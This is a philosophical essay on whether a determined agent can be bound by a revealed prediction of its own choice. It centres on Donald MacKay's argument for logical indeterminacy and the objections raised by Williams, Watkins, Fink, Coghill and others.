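# Self-prediction and the open future of a determined agent

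## Determinism, prediction and the predictor inside the world

Self-prediction is an agent's attempt to know, before it acts, what it will do. Suppose a woman is about to vote in a yes-or-no referendum when someone hands her a slip of paper with the prediction that she will vote yes. The writer of the slip worked this out from a complete physical description of her brain and surroundings. She may vote yes as she intended, or vote no because she resents the prediction. She may also wonder why the writer was so sure, reconsider her reasons, and vote either way. In each case, reading the slip is one of the causes of her vote.

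Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers and physicists have asked what such a slip can settle for its reader. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no calculating machine can fully predict its own future states. In 1960 the British physicist Donald MacKay argued that the voter would not be mistaken if she refused to believe the slip. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, starts from very simple machines that do the opposite of whatever anyone tells them they will do. All three hold that their conclusions are true even in a deterministic world.

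### Determinism and Laplace's intelligence

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. If S(t) is the state of the whole world at time t, then in a deterministic world, for any starting time t₀ and any later time t, a law-like function takes S(t₀) to exactly one S(t). The function must be law-like because even in a world of pure chance, someone could draw up a table afterwards that pairs each state with whatever happened to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes the fixing as logical entailment. A full description of the world at t₀ and a full statement of the laws together imply the description at t, much as axioms imply a theorem.

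The state has to be complete, which is more demanding than it sounds. In the encyclopedia entry's example, a woman glances at Sirius, likes how it looks, and decides to stay outside longer. The light she saw had entered the solar system only about a day earlier, so a perfect account of the whole solar system a month before she decided would have left out one of the causes of her decision.

Nobody knows whether our world is deterministic. Newtonian mechanics, long the model of a deterministic theory, permits cases in which a body arrives from infinitely far away with no trace of it in any earlier state. Several interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic, although the theory is often thought to have refuted determinism. The arguments about self-prediction concern what would follow if determinism were true, so they do not depend on whether it is.

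The usual picture of determinism comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the English translation of an 1814 essay, Laplace (1902) imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the situation of everything in it at one instant, and can calculate what follows. For such an intelligence "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes". Laplace thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from this, though astronomy gave a faint idea of it. His main example was a comet. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same one, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how far Jupiter and Saturn had disturbed its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun at about the beginning of April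 1759. Laplace reports that observation confirmed Clairaut's prediction.

Laplace's image combines two claims, that the future is fixed and that someone could know it. Keil (2008), in *Determinism*, advises keeping them separate, because determinism concerns what is the case and predictability concerns what anyone can know. For example, a ball on an idealised billiard table with a round post in the middle obeys deterministic laws. But two shots along almost the same line move further apart each time they strike the post, so after several collisions even a tiny error in measuring the initial direction ruins the forecast. Parts of an indeterministic world could also be highly predictable.

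### Predictors outside and inside the world

Better measurement would help with the billiard ball. A limit of another sort appears once one asks where the predictor is.

External predictability means that a predictor outside the universe could calculate everything that happens if it knew the universe's complete state and laws. Embedded predictability means that a predictor inside the universe, whether a person or a computer, could do the same. Ismael calls these prediction "from without" and "from within". Strictly speaking, Laplace's intelligence is an external predictor. Keil points out that physically detecting information always uses energy, so an intelligence that gathered its data in the normal way would disturb the state it was recording.

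An embedded prediction is a physical event. It may be ink on a slip, a sound, or a pattern of charge in a memory chip, and the calculation behind it uses power and gives off heat. All of this is part of the state of the world, as the vote is, and has effects. In a deterministic world, the earlier state fixes both what someone writes on the slip and the vote, but nothing in the definition of determinism guarantees that the two will match. The external predictor avoids this difficulty because its conclusion lies outside the world and changes nothing there. It can work out both the vote and whether the slip is right.

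The effects of a prediction are often too small to matter. Clairaut's pages of arithmetic in principle exerted a gravitational pull on the comet, but it was too small to need correcting for. Ismael gives the tides in New Zealand and the winner of an Oscar as examples of things a forecaster can predict while almost ignoring his own influence. But a published election forecast affects who votes, and stock traders act on one another's forecasts.

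How much a prediction disturbs a person depends mainly on whether she learns of it. A prediction is revealed if the agent learns it before acting, and concealed if she does not. Suppose someone writes down how a woman will vote. If the prediction stays in a sealed envelope until the polls close, he only has to work out how she votes when left alone. If she reads it before voting, he must find a prediction that she will fulfil after reading it, and whether one exists depends on what she is like.

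If the voter gets the same data as the writer and works out the prediction herself before acting, it counts as revealed, even if nobody tells her. An external predictor cannot reveal a prediction and remain external, because a slip that it passed into the polling station would be another event in the world. Ismael emphasizes this point. She argues that the standpoint that gives access to the total state of the world is cut off from the standpoint of someone who could act against the prediction.

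### What could settle a choice

Is the woman's vote already settled as she walks through the door? The question has at least three meanings, and much of the dispute depends on how they are connected.

Physical fact settles a choice if the earlier state of the world and the laws of nature entail what the choice will be. On the usual understanding of determinism, physical fact settled every choice long before the chooser was born. Ismael, however, distinguishes three kinds of determinism and denies that all of them have this consequence.

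What an agent can know settles her choice if the information available to her beforehand is enough for her to work out how she will choose. A choice can be physically settled without being settled in this sense. In the sealed envelope case, the writer may know how the voter will vote, and all the causes of the vote may already be in place, but the voter has no way to find out.

All deliberation takes some facts as given. The voter takes it as given that the ballot has two boxes, that the polls close at ten and that it is raining, and she does not deliberate about whether to stop the rain. On Ismael's practical account, a fact is fixed from an agent's standpoint if her actions make no difference to it. People do not deliberate about whether the sun should rise tomorrow, because their decisions have a negligible effect on it, whereas a decision to raise one's right hand has a large effect on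 whether the hand goes up. A choice would be settled in this practical sense if the agent had to take it as given and reason from it, as the voter does with the rain.

Suppose the woman has voted yes in every referendum for thirty years. She has good grounds to expect that she will vote yes again, but philosophers disagree about whether that expectation belongs among her premises when she decides how to vote. They also disagree about the inference from physical facts to what she must take as given, which is what makes determinism alarming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Laplace's intelligence watching a human life as one watches a marionette that is unaware of its strings. The image disturbs people because the strings exist, whether or not anyone is there to predict the future from them.

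### Determinism and fatalism

Fatalism is the view that an outcome will happen whatever one decides. In the encyclopedia's account, the guarantee comes from the will of the gods, their foreknowledge or some purpose built into the universe, not from the laws of nature. If the woman were fated to vote yes, she could decide to vote no and still vote yes because her pencil slipped or she misread the ballot.

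Determinism contains nothing of this kind. In a deterministic world the causes of her vote run through her deliberation, and in the ordinary case, had she decided on no, she would have voted no. A determinist will add that for her to have decided differently, something in the past or in the laws would have had to be different too. That may be troubling enough, but it gives her no reason to stop thinking the matter over, because her thinking is one of the steps by which the vote comes about. (With the result of the whole referendum things are otherwise, since one ballot among millions rarely changes it. But that is arithmetic, and fate has no part in it.)

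Keil also distinguishes determinism from the idea in the saying "que sera, sera", which people often confuse with it. "What will be will be" is a tautology. It is as true in a world of pure chance as in a deterministic one, and it implies nothing about what has to happen.

### Three kinds of indeterminacy

A choice might be open in more than one sense. Fink's *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* distinguishes indeterminacy in the world, in someone's knowledge and in logic.

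Determinism denies that there is indeterminacy in the world, which Fink calls ontic indeterminacy. On the most familiar reading of quantum mechanics, even the fullest possible description of a radium atom leaves open when it will decay. Fink doubts that this kind of indeterminacy would help a free agent. He thinks a chance event in the voter's brain at the critical moment would make her vote arbitrary and reduce her responsibility for it.

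Epistemic indeterminacy is a gap in knowledge, and the kind of gap depends on whose knowledge it is. An observer may fail to predict the vote because he overlooked an influence, used too simple a model of the brain, or had too little computing power. He could in principle correct all of these. The voter's own ignorance of how she will vote is different, because she has to regard both options as possible while she weighs them. Fink remarks that if she already knew the result, one would look for her decision in the past.

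MacKay calls a choice logically indeterminate if no prediction of it exists that the chooser would be wrong to reject, even if an observer can predict it. MacKay distinguishes this from ignorance. Someone ignorant of a fact lacks a truth that she would be mistaken not to accept if she met it. On MacKay's view, a voter whose choice an observer has correctly predicted lacks no such truth, because she would not be mistaken to reject the prediction, even though the observer is correct to believe it. Fink rejects this view and attributes the voter's position to ignorance.

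These distinctions apply to machines as well as to voters. Keil describes a deterministic automaton as a system whose starting state, input and program completely determine its output, and one can imagine such an automaton in the woman's place, about to print a 0 or a 1. A program has access to its source code when it can read the full text of the instructions it runs. Such a program can try to work out its next output from that text, and it does so as part of the same run that produces the output.

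## MacKay's argument that no prediction binds the chooser

MacKay (1922–1987) worked on information theory, early artificial intelligence and the brain. He came to the problem of free will by imagining a cerebroscope, an instrument that would let a person watch any part of her own brain at work. He recalled putting a puzzle about it to the Ratio Club, a small group of scientists that included Alan Turing, in about 1952 (quoted in Coghill, 2023, *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*). If a person points the cerebroscope at the part of her brain that handles vision, seeing the picture changes what the picture is supposed to show. MacKay often compared this to the howl a loudspeaker makes when someone puts a microphone in front of it.

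MacKay thought a report in words would avoid the problem with vision. But if the report describes the part of the agent's brain that stores her beliefs, then believing it adds a belief that the report does not mention. If someone adds that belief to the report, she has one more thing to believe, and so on.

After a brief mention in 1954, MacKay made this puzzle into an argument about free will in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice", a 1960 paper in the journal *Mind*. He returned to it in a 1967 lecture, *Freedom of Action in a Mechanistic Universe*. His target in the 1960 paper was what he called the stock argument against freedom, which Norman (2004) quotes in full in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*. According to this argument, if physics determines everything in my brain, and someone could infer my decisions from what happens there, then a fully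 informed observer could be certain of my choice before I made it, and my impression of freedom would be an illusion due to ignorance of the true state of affairs. MacKay grants both suppositions for the sake of argument but denies that the conclusion follows, and he thinks the mistake is in the word "ignorance".

Many defenders of free will have instead appealed to physical indeterminacy, usually in quantum mechanics. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay, like Fink, thought this would not help. He suspected that some events in the brain are physically undetermined, but he expected them to show up as new ideas that come to mind unbidden.

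### The steps of the argument

MacKay's argument depends on when a statement binds a person, or has an "unconditional claim to the assent" of that person. It does so if she would be mistaken not to believe it, whatever she now believes. One of his examples is a forecast of the time of sunset. The sun will set at that time whether or not she believes the forecast, so she is right if she accepts it and wrong if she rejects it. In a 1978 exchange with the philosopher William Hasker, which Coghill quotes, MacKay put this as two questions: would the person be correct if she believed the statement, and would she be incorrect if she disbelieved it? The claim is unconditional only if both answers are yes.

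Now imagine an observer who knows the complete state of a woman's brain and surroundings, knows the laws of nature, and can calculate without limit. She is deciding what to have for breakfast. MacKay's argument then has six steps:

1. Her brain is a deterministic system.
2. She cannot gain or lose a belief without some change in the part of her brain that stores her beliefs.
3. The observer's description gives the complete state of that part as it is before she has read the description. It therefore does not include her believing the description.
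4. If she believes the description, the state of that part changes and the description goes out of date. She would be incorrect to believe it, so it has no unconditional claim to her assent.
5. The observer may try to correct the description in advance for the effect of her believing it. But a corrected description, if there is one, is accurate only if she does believe it. She would not be incorrect to disbelieve it, so it has no unconditional claim to her assent either.
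6. Any prediction of her choice rests on a description of one of these two sorts. So no prediction of her choice has an unconditional claim to her assent until she has chosen.

The argument applies only to predictions revealed to the chooser. If the observer keeps his description to himself, he can predict her breakfast every morning without error.

The argument also applies to only one part of the brain. In *Man as a Mechanism*, a talk to fellow Christians, MacKay (1960) compares three descriptions of a person's brain that a scientist might write down and show her. The first is of the part that controls her metabolism, and nothing changes if she believes it. The second is of the part that controls her breathing, and the excitement of reading it may alter the rate. But a scientist who knows he will show her the description can work out this effect beforehand and write down a rate that will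 be right once she has read it. The third is of the part that is waiting to receive the description. MacKay says the scientist cannot allow in advance for the effect of reading this one, because it would be right only if her brain were already in the state that reading it was going to produce.

MacKay's argument is more specific than the familiar point that observing a thing disturbs it. Coghill notes that telling the chooser the weather is nice would also change her brain, but that change would be irrelevant.

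### The corrected prediction

In the paper on physical indeterminateness, where he credits Karl Popper with the basic point, MacKay says that an observer who tries to correct the description will be "logically chasing his own tail". He must allow for the effect of his prediction, then for the effect of having allowed for it, and so on without end. As Norman puts it, the observer would need to have already completed the calculation in order to complete it.

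An endless series of corrections does not show that there is no answer for them to approach. Suppose someone asks for a number that is equal to half of itself plus three. One could start with a guess of zero and correct it to three, then to four and a half, then to five and a quarter, and never finish. But the answer is six, as anyone can check. Fink makes this objection to both Popper and MacKay, and thinks that an observer could in principle find predictions that already include the effect of announcing them. Whether such a prediction exists in a given case is a mathematical question, and MacKay's argument is safer if it does not depend on the answer.

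According to Coghill, MacKay has a reply even if an observer finds a description that will be true if and only if the chooser believes it. MacKay agrees that she would be correct to believe it, but argues that she would also be correct to disbelieve it, because it would then be false. She makes no mistake either way, so the description does not bind her.

The choice between porridge and prunes is MacKay's own example. Suppose the woman will take porridge if nobody tells her anything. The observer could give her an uncorrected slip, which describes her brain as it is now and concludes that she will take porridge. Or he could give her a corrected slip, which describes her brain as it will be once she believes the slip. Suppose that in that state she will take prunes. In the table, "true" and "false" apply to the whole slip, the description together with the choice.

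| Statement | If she believes it | If she does not believe it | Is she wrong to reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected slip: porridge | False, because it leaves out her new belief | True if she never reads it; false if she reads and rejects it, because her state has changed | No |
| Corrected slip: prunes | True | False, because it includes a belief she does not have | No |
| Forecast: the sun will set at 5.41 | True | True | Yes |

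After MacKay's talk, an audience member, Major C. W. Hume, suggested a trick. A scientist calculates that if he tells a man he will choose porridge, the man will choose prunes "out of cussedness". So the scientist writes down "prunes" in private and says "porridge" aloud. His private prediction comes true even though he has spoken to the man. MacKay answered that the scientist could not claim that the man ought to believe what he was told, and that the private prediction would lose its validity if the scientist offered it to him. The trick produces another concealed prediction, and MacKay had never denied that such predictions can be right.

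The reply about corrected slips weakens MacKay's conclusion. In the 1960 talk he says that the chooser would be wrong to believe what the scientist has written, and in the *Mind* paper he calls such predictions "strictly incredible" for her. But she can believe a corrected slip and be right, so MacKay can claim only that she would not be wrong to reject it. That is still enough for logical indeterminacy as he defines it, though it is less startling than his original claim.

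In 1978 Hasker proposed a prediction that includes the claim that the chooser will believe it. MacKay answered that in the "court of logic" her disbelief would still make it false. Hasker then objected that MacKay had set up his standard so that nothing could ever meet it. I think Hasker has found a real weakness, which the sunset example shows. Suppose the slip reads, "The sun will set at 5.41, and you will believe this slip." If she disbelieves it, the second clause is false and so the slip is false. By MacKay's test she would not be wrong to reject it. But she has no more control over the sunset than she did before. The slip fails the test only because of the clause about her belief, and the part about the sun still binds her.

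A complete description of an agent's brain, including her beliefs, has no claim to her assent, but it does not follow that the simple prediction "you will have porridge for breakfast" has none.

Coghill has a different objection to the corrected slip. MacKay's definition of freedom requires that the chooser be able to falsify any prediction if she knew of it. Suppose the observer finds a slip that she will believe if he shows it to her, and that will then be true. In a deterministic world, once he has shown it to her, she cannot disbelieve it, even though she would not be incorrect to do so. Coghill regards this as a strong counterexample. MacKay could answer that his two questions were always hypothetical, and that asking what would be true if she disbelieved the slip does not imply that she might. This answer protects his claim about assent, but it still leaves her without the ability that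 his definition of freedom requires.

### Does every belief change the relevant state?

In *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, MacKay (1985) says the second step of the argument, that beliefs cannot change without a change in the brain, is a working assumption of brain science "and it is no more". On this assumption, when a person has a certain experience, something must be true of their nervous system that would not be true otherwise. He adds that the correspondence need not be one to one, since several different patterns of activity might go with exactly the same experience of seeing a sheet of paper.

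This looseness does not weaken the argument, which requires that a change of belief involve a change in the brain; the converse need not hold. Opponents who hold that beliefs can change without any physical change cannot use the standard argument against freedom, because that argument infers the choice from the state of the brain.

The argument's weakness is that it applies only to complete descriptions. When the woman reads the slip, some of her brain activity changes, so a complete description must go out of date. But much of the activity stays the same, so a partial description may remain accurate. If the observer writes only that she dislikes prunes, she can read and believe this, and it may still be true afterwards. The first four steps rule out a complete and binding description of her beliefs, but they don't rule out a partial one, which may be all that anyone needs to predict what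 she will do.

A process can pass MacKay's test for openness without being a choice. MacKay thinks the scientist can predict her breathing by correcting for the excitement of reading. But suppose that her breathing quickens only if she believes the slip. Then the corrected rate is right if and only if she believes it. By the two questions of 1978, she would not be wrong to reject it, and her breathing would be logically indeterminate in the same sense as her breakfast. Yet nobody would conclude that she had chosen to breathe faster, so MacKay needs a further criterion to distinguish choices from other processes that pass his test.

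### Sneezes and settled preferences

In the paper on porridge and prunes, MacKay asks when we would admit that an action was not free. He answers that we would if someone could write down a prediction of it and offer it to us, and we had no power to help or hinder its fulfilment. A sneeze meets this condition once it is far enough advanced, as do a blink and a jerk of the knee, and MacKay calls such actions involuntary. He calls actions like choosing porridge voluntary, even if physics determines every one of them, because a prediction of the choice becomes for the chooser "merely an invitation to choose how to act". There is also a class of "spontaneous" actions, which are physically undetermined. Based on what he describes as a cursory survey, MacKay suggests that this test separates all the actions we call voluntary from all those we call involuntary.

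It gives the expected answer for the sneeze. If the observer tells her that she is about to sneeze when it is already too late to stop, she will sneeze whether or not she believes him, so she would be right to believe him and wrong not to. Her beliefs have changed, which makes the earlier complete description of her brain out of date, but the sneeze does not depend on the part that changed.

But plenty of voluntary actions are just as hard to change. Coghill gives the example of his own hotel breakfasts. An observer who looked at his brain beforehand could predict that he would have the full English without beans. If the observer told him so, Coghill would believe it, because he would never have beans with a full English. He concludes only that someone can give a chooser a correct prediction that the chooser will believe.

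The example becomes a stronger objection when we apply MacKay's two questions to it. Coghill would be correct to believe that he will have no beans. He would also be incorrect to disbelieve it, provided that his dislike is firm enough to survive a moment of doubt about the prediction, because he would then leave the beans off anyway. The prediction therefore has the same claim to his assent as the forecast of the sunset. Under MacKay's test, leaving the beans off belongs in the same class as sneezing, even though it is an ordinary voluntary choice that he could give a reason for.

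One reply that MacKay's texts suggest is that a prediction loses its scientific validity when the observer offers it to the chooser, even if the chooser decides to go along with it. The observer calculated it from a state the chooser is no longer in, so the calculation doesn't support the prediction even if it comes true. This is right about a prediction calculated only for the case where the observer says nothing. But the observer can also calculate what Coghill will do if he reads the slip and believes it, and what he will do if he reads it and dismisses it. If the answer is "no beans" in every case, the prediction is still supported when the observer hands it over.

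Coghill, defending MacKay against another critic, says that telling the chooser the prediction need not change what he does and only makes it open. This is psychologically plausible, since a man who hears that he will not have beans may well think again for a second and then leave them off as usual. But if "open" means only that he thinks again, it no longer means that he could reject the prediction without being wrong. This man would be wrong to reject it, because he does leave the beans off.

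The strongest reply concerns power. MacKay's condition for an involuntary action was that the person has no power to help or hinder it. Coghill has the power to order beans, but someone in the last moment before a sneeze has no power to hold it back. This difference is real, and it correctly classes the breakfast as voluntary and the sneeze as involuntary. It exists because Coghill would have had beans if he had decided on them, whereas deciding not to sneeze would have changed nothing. But that explanation does not come from MacKay's argument about descriptions, and it needs no mention of observers or slips of paper. Many philosophers who think freedom is compatible with determinism have said something like it.

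MacKay wavers about this power. In the same paper he says that the chooser certainly has the power to falsify the observer's prediction, and that an observer who keeps quiet only denies her the opportunity. In a 1971 reply to critics, which Coghill quotes, he grants that a chooser who thought he could falsify the observers' "secret expectations" would be deluding himself. The two statements are consistent if MacKay means only the power to go against a prediction after hearing it. That may be a real power in the choice between porridge and prunes, but Coghill will never use it in the case of the beans, whatever anyone tells him.

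The argument therefore covers fewer actions than MacKay hoped. It works only where the choice depends on what the chooser believes about the prediction, as it may when she is hesitating between two dishes she likes about equally. This excludes choices she would make whatever she believed about it, including many of the choices that people make for the firmest reasons and would be least likely to describe as outside their control.

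### The inside story and the outside story

Suppose the argument works for the porridge. MacKay reasons that if the woman would be wrong to believe what the observer has written while she is making up her mind, there must be something else she would be right to believe. She would be right to believe that she has a decision to make, that nobody will make it unless she does, that it will turn out the way she makes it, and that she will be responsible for it.

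These statements belong to what MacKay later called the "I-story". He pictures it as a long list on a blackboard of things a person would be lying to deny, such as that she sees a sheet of paper or feels sorry for Joe. The "brain-story" describes the same person from outside, in terms of patterns of firing cells. He does not think either story reports the causes of what is in the other. He compares this to a lamp signalling from a ship. A physicist could describe the flashes completely enough for someone to reproduce them exactly, without ever mentioning that the ship is in trouble. The flashes are the message, so the physicist would not have missed an extra event. MacKay uses "nothing-buttery" for the mistake of concluding from such a complete description that there is no message.

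For most purposes, she can accept both the inside and outside stories. She can read what her brain does when she sees red or feels sad, and agree with all of it. But she cannot accept the outside story's account of what she now believes, because a complete outside story cannot include her acceptance of it. The observer can accept his own brain-story about her and also share her inside story, since he knows from his own experience what it is to have a decision to make.

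In one discussion someone suggested to MacKay that this was only the old Stoic view. A falling stone that could think would believe that it fell of its own free will, though from outside we can see that it had no choice. MacKay rejected the comparison, in a passage that Norman quotes. The Stoic's stone is in error, and he denies that the chooser is. The outside data show that her bodily processes are determined, and he does not accept that this is the same as showing that she is. Norman adds a reason for treating the cases differently. The stone's thinking would have no part in its fall, so it would be wrong to take the credit. (Whether the observer and the chooser can both be right, without truth itself becoming relative to the person, is something MacKay's critics disputed at length.)

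Once she has eaten, the difficulty disappears. The observer can show her the envelope, with the description of her brain and the word "porridge", and she would now be correct to believe all of it and wrong to deny it, because her beliefs can no longer alter the state it describes. MacKay expects the two stories to fit together now, so that one can check either against the other. But she does not have to agree that she was ignorant before. In a 1965 passage that Norman quotes, MacKay says that the only agreement possible in retrospect is that each of them was justified in what they believed. She can tell the observer that he was right about her, and that she would still have made no mistake if she had rejected his prediction beforehand.

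MacKay liked to conclude that her immediate future, including her taking porridge, is not inevitable for her. Coghill objects that he has confused two claims. In a deterministic world it is necessary that if her brain is in a certain state and nobody disturbs it, she takes porridge. She can accept this conditional statement in advance, as anyone can. But taking porridge is not thereby necessary, for her or for the observer, since her brain might have been in another state. The objection is sound, and MacKay would have done better to avoid the word "inevitable". It does not affect his two questions, because they concern only whether a statement would be true if she believed it and whether it would be true if she did not. A statement of the time of sunset would be true in both cases, though it is not a necessary truth.

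Major Hume had also asked whether one could set up the same situation in a computer program. MacKay replied that one could set up its logical aspects, but that a computer handles only symbols that stand for beliefs. He thought that only persons believe, not machines or even brains, so the question of what was true for the computer did not arise. In 1985 he still dismissed claims that the robots of the day were conscious, but he saw no technical reason to deny, or to assert, that an artificial system could be the brain of a conscious person.

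MacKay also considers what happens when two people talk and each tries to form a picture of the other's aims and standards. A complete description of either person would have to include that person's picture of the other, so it would depend on what both of them are thinking. MacKay therefore concludes that neither has a complete account of their joint future that they would be wrong to reject. An observer who joins the woman for breakfast and talks with her loses the advantage he had behind the glass. A third scientist who silently watched them both could still, in principle, predict what each would eat.

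## Whether a prediction can be true for observers and not binding on the chooser

MacKay claimed that the woman would not be wrong to reject the observer's prediction, and also that she is not ignorant of anything, because until she chooses her breakfast there is no single truth about it for her to know. He needed the second, stronger claim to answer the stock argument against freedom, which is that her sense of freedom comes from ignorance.

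Suppose again that she will take porridge if nobody tells her anything, and prunes if she believes a prediction. One reading of MacKay makes truth relative to a standpoint. "She will take porridge" is then true for the silent observer but, until she has chosen, neither true nor false for her, so she is not ignorant for failing to believe it. On the other reading, the sentence is true for everybody, but she is the one person who cannot correctly believe it. She is then ignorant of a truth, and nobody can fix that by telling her, because if she believed the prediction she would take prunes.

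### A truth that one person cannot believe

Suppose the curtains are closed and a neighbour tells the woman, "It is raining and you do not believe it." This may well be true, and the neighbour and the observer can both believe it. She cannot correctly believe it, because she would then have to believe that it is raining, which would make the second half false. But nobody would conclude that whether it is raining depends on a person's standpoint. Tomorrow she can agree that it was raining and that she did not believe it.

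The philosopher C. J. F. Williams raised an objection of this kind in the journal *Analysis* in 1960, about nine months after MacKay's paper in *Mind*. His example was a statement that a man is mistaken in believing something. The man cannot accept the statement and keep the belief, but the statement can still be true. Williams granted that the chooser cannot accept the observer's prediction, but he denied that this makes its truth relative. He argued that if it is true for anybody that she will take porridge, it is true for everybody, including people who cannot express it. Norman reports the further point that if MacKay's reasoning established relativity, no statement about anyone's false belief could be true for everybody either.

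MacKay replied in 1961 that he accepted Williams's principle and was only arguing for its converse, that a proposition untrue for somebody cannot be true for everybody. The converse is hard to deny, but MacKay's argument assumes what is in dispute, that the prediction is untrue for the woman. Williams had granted that she would be wrong if she believed the prediction. It does not follow that the prediction is untrue for her now, when she has not heard of it.

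In the same reply, MacKay proposed keeping the word "true" for propositions that hold for everyone, and calling the prediction "valid" for isolated observers and "logically indeterminate" for the agent until after the event. He also pointed out that the man in Williams's example has made a mistake and may correct it if he hears about it, whereas the chooser has made no mistake, and telling her about her brain only makes the description out of date. This difference is real, but it concerns what each of them can do about a truth they lack, and it gives no reason to think that the truth changes from person to person.

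MacKay sometimes called his view "logical relativity", after Einstein, and Norman insists that it is relativity and not relativism. He says a detached third party would be right to think that the observer and the woman are both right, although they believe different things, because each belief suits its holder's position. But the comparison with Einstein fails. In Einstein's theory, two observers in relative motion can disagree about whether two distant events happened at the same time, and both can be right. The woman and the observer do not disagree in this way. Both rightly believe that she has a decision to make and that nobody will make it for her. He also believes that she will take porridge, and she would not be right to believe that she won't.

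Norman's image of an "epistemic blank cheque" also favours the second reading. He suggests that the woman could write the observer such a cheque by believing his prediction without knowing what it was. Norman thinks she would be justified in this, and that the trouble starts only when someone tells her the prediction. But if truth were relative to her standpoint, she should not believe the prediction even before hearing it, since nothing in the envelope would be true for her.

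### Watkins and the missing condition

Some sentences seem true for one audience and false for another only because they are incomplete. Coghill once told an audience in Birmingham that the sun would set at 5.41. They accepted this until he explained that he meant sunset in Livingston, in Scotland. Once someone adds the place, the sentence is true or false for everyone.

In 1971 the philosopher John Watkins proposed to complete MacKay's prediction in a similar way. Like Popper, Watkins was an indeterminist, and he agreed with MacKay that a free choice is not determined. He disliked the idea that a statement could be true for one person and not for another, and he set out to improve MacKay's argument by removing that idea. Fink, who finds the result convincing, describes the method as adding *ceteris paribus* clauses, which restrict a prediction to cases where other things stay equal. In the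 breakfast example, the amended prediction is that the woman will take porridge provided she learns of no prediction.

The observer believes that if the woman learns of no prediction, she will take porridge. Because he has kept quiet, he also knows that she has learned of none, so he can infer that she will take porridge. The woman can read the same conditional and correctly believe it. But by reading it she has learned of a prediction, so its condition is now false and she can no longer use it to work out her breakfast. MacKay was therefore right that the two are in different positions. They differ in which premises each can hold together, but neither has to give up a truth that the other has.

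Coghill thinks that Watkins failed. He complains that much of the paper discusses side cases that MacKay did not dispute, such as a third party who monitors the experiment and gets word to the chooser. He also thinks that Watkins noticed the importance of the conditional but did not fully develop the argument from it. That criticism may be fair, but the argument, when fully developed, does achieve what Watkins wanted.

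MacKay rejected the amendment in his reply of the same year. But in a passage that Coghill quotes, he granted that the chooser has no reason to deny that the distant observers have a prediction they are correct to believe. He added that the prediction may cover both what the chooser will do and what he will believe at the time. Coghill rightly regards this as a concession, though MacKay did not. A woman who accepts that other people have the correct answer about what she will eat, and that she does not, is ignorant in the ordinary sense of the word.

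Watkins's paper is also part of a dispute about agents whose brains someone else controls with a device. According to Coghill, MacKay held that such control would justify a plea of diminished responsibility, and that the responsibility would pass to the manipulator. This is sensible, but it follows from MacKay's test only for some devices. Suppose a device moves the woman's hand to the porridge whatever she believes. The prediction of porridge then binds her as the forecast of sunset does, and her movement correctly counts as involuntary under the test. Now suppose the device implants a craving for porridge, but one weak enough that she would switch to prunes if she heard a prediction. She would not be wrong to reject the prediction, so her choice passes the test, although someone else caused the craving. If responsibility still passes to the manipulator, the reason must be how she came to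 want porridge.

### What MacKay required of a true prediction

P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans criticized MacKay's use of the word "true". In their first paper, in 1970, they treated the problem as an equation in which the action depends on the prediction that is supposed to match it. In their second, in 1972, they criticized MacKay's standard for truth. He counted a prediction as true only if it would stay true whether or not anyone revealed it to the chooser, and whether or not she believed it. But what she hears and believes is among the causes of what she does. A standard that doesn't allow the prediction to depend on such causes excludes predictions of her choices without any argument about freedom.

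The standard gives odd results elsewhere too. Someone whispers that the cat will sleep until noon, and it does. If he had shouted this into the cat's ear, the cat would have woken up and the prediction would have been false. But the prediction he whispered was true, and it was not logically indeterminate whether the cat would sleep until noon.

MacKay could reply that he distinguishes "true" from "valid" and is only reserving "true" for a special purpose. But then his claim that no true prediction of the chooser's decision exists means only that no prediction would remain correct if she heard it and rejected it. His opponent doesn't need such a prediction, because the stock argument requires only that a fully informed observer could be certain of her choice, and MacKay allows that the observer's prediction is valid. Writing in 1971, the philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum also thought that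 MacKay had failed to reconcile freedom with determinism.

MacKay answered his critics in 1971 and 1973 and, according to Fink, gave the impression of having defended his view successfully. Some of the critics were easy to answer. I. J. Good had treated the argument as a point about how fast the predictor and the chooser can calculate, and Irving Thalberg had taken it to imply that future brain states have no causes. Coghill classes both as misunderstandings. The objection to relative truth is different, because someone can accept every step of the argument about the two slips and still raise it.

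### Ignorance that can come and go

Fink rejects relative truth, which leaves him with only the chooser's ignorance, and he regards that ignorance as essential to a free choice. But he allows that some predictions would stay true after someone had told her about them. These are awkward for him because they would remove the ignorance he thinks she needs.

Fink's solution depends on the difference between knowing something and having it in mind. A person knows her own telephone number all day but thinks of it only now and then. Fink suggests that a woman who has learned what she will choose stops deliberating while she is thinking of the answer, and may resume once she is thinking of something else. He admits that such a stream of consciousness may seem "a little schizophrenic", but he sees no contradiction in it, and perhaps there is none. Still, her deliberation would then depend on a lapse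 of attention. Fink's account implies that if she remembered the answer while weighing her reasons, she would have to stop, even if the reasons were good and about to lead her to that answer.

### Coghill's repair

Coghill tries to keep the open future without relative truth. He starts with the modal fallacy, the confusion behind MacKay's word "inevitable". Let B be the state of the part of the woman's brain that stores her beliefs, and A the act of taking porridge. Determinism supports □(B ⊃ A), "necessarily, if B then A", but not B ⊃ □A, "if B, then necessarily A".

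The repair compares two situations, which Coghill calls worlds. In the first, the observer keeps quiet. B is the case, so A follows. Coghill adds that nobody can undo what has happened, so B counts as necessary from then on, and so does A. In this world the prediction is binding on everyone, including the woman. In the second world, the observer tells her about B, which prevents her brain from being in state B. Nothing about A follows from □(B ⊃ A) together with "not B". Coghill infers that both A and its opposite are possible, which he writes ◇A & ◇¬A, and that her future is therefore open.

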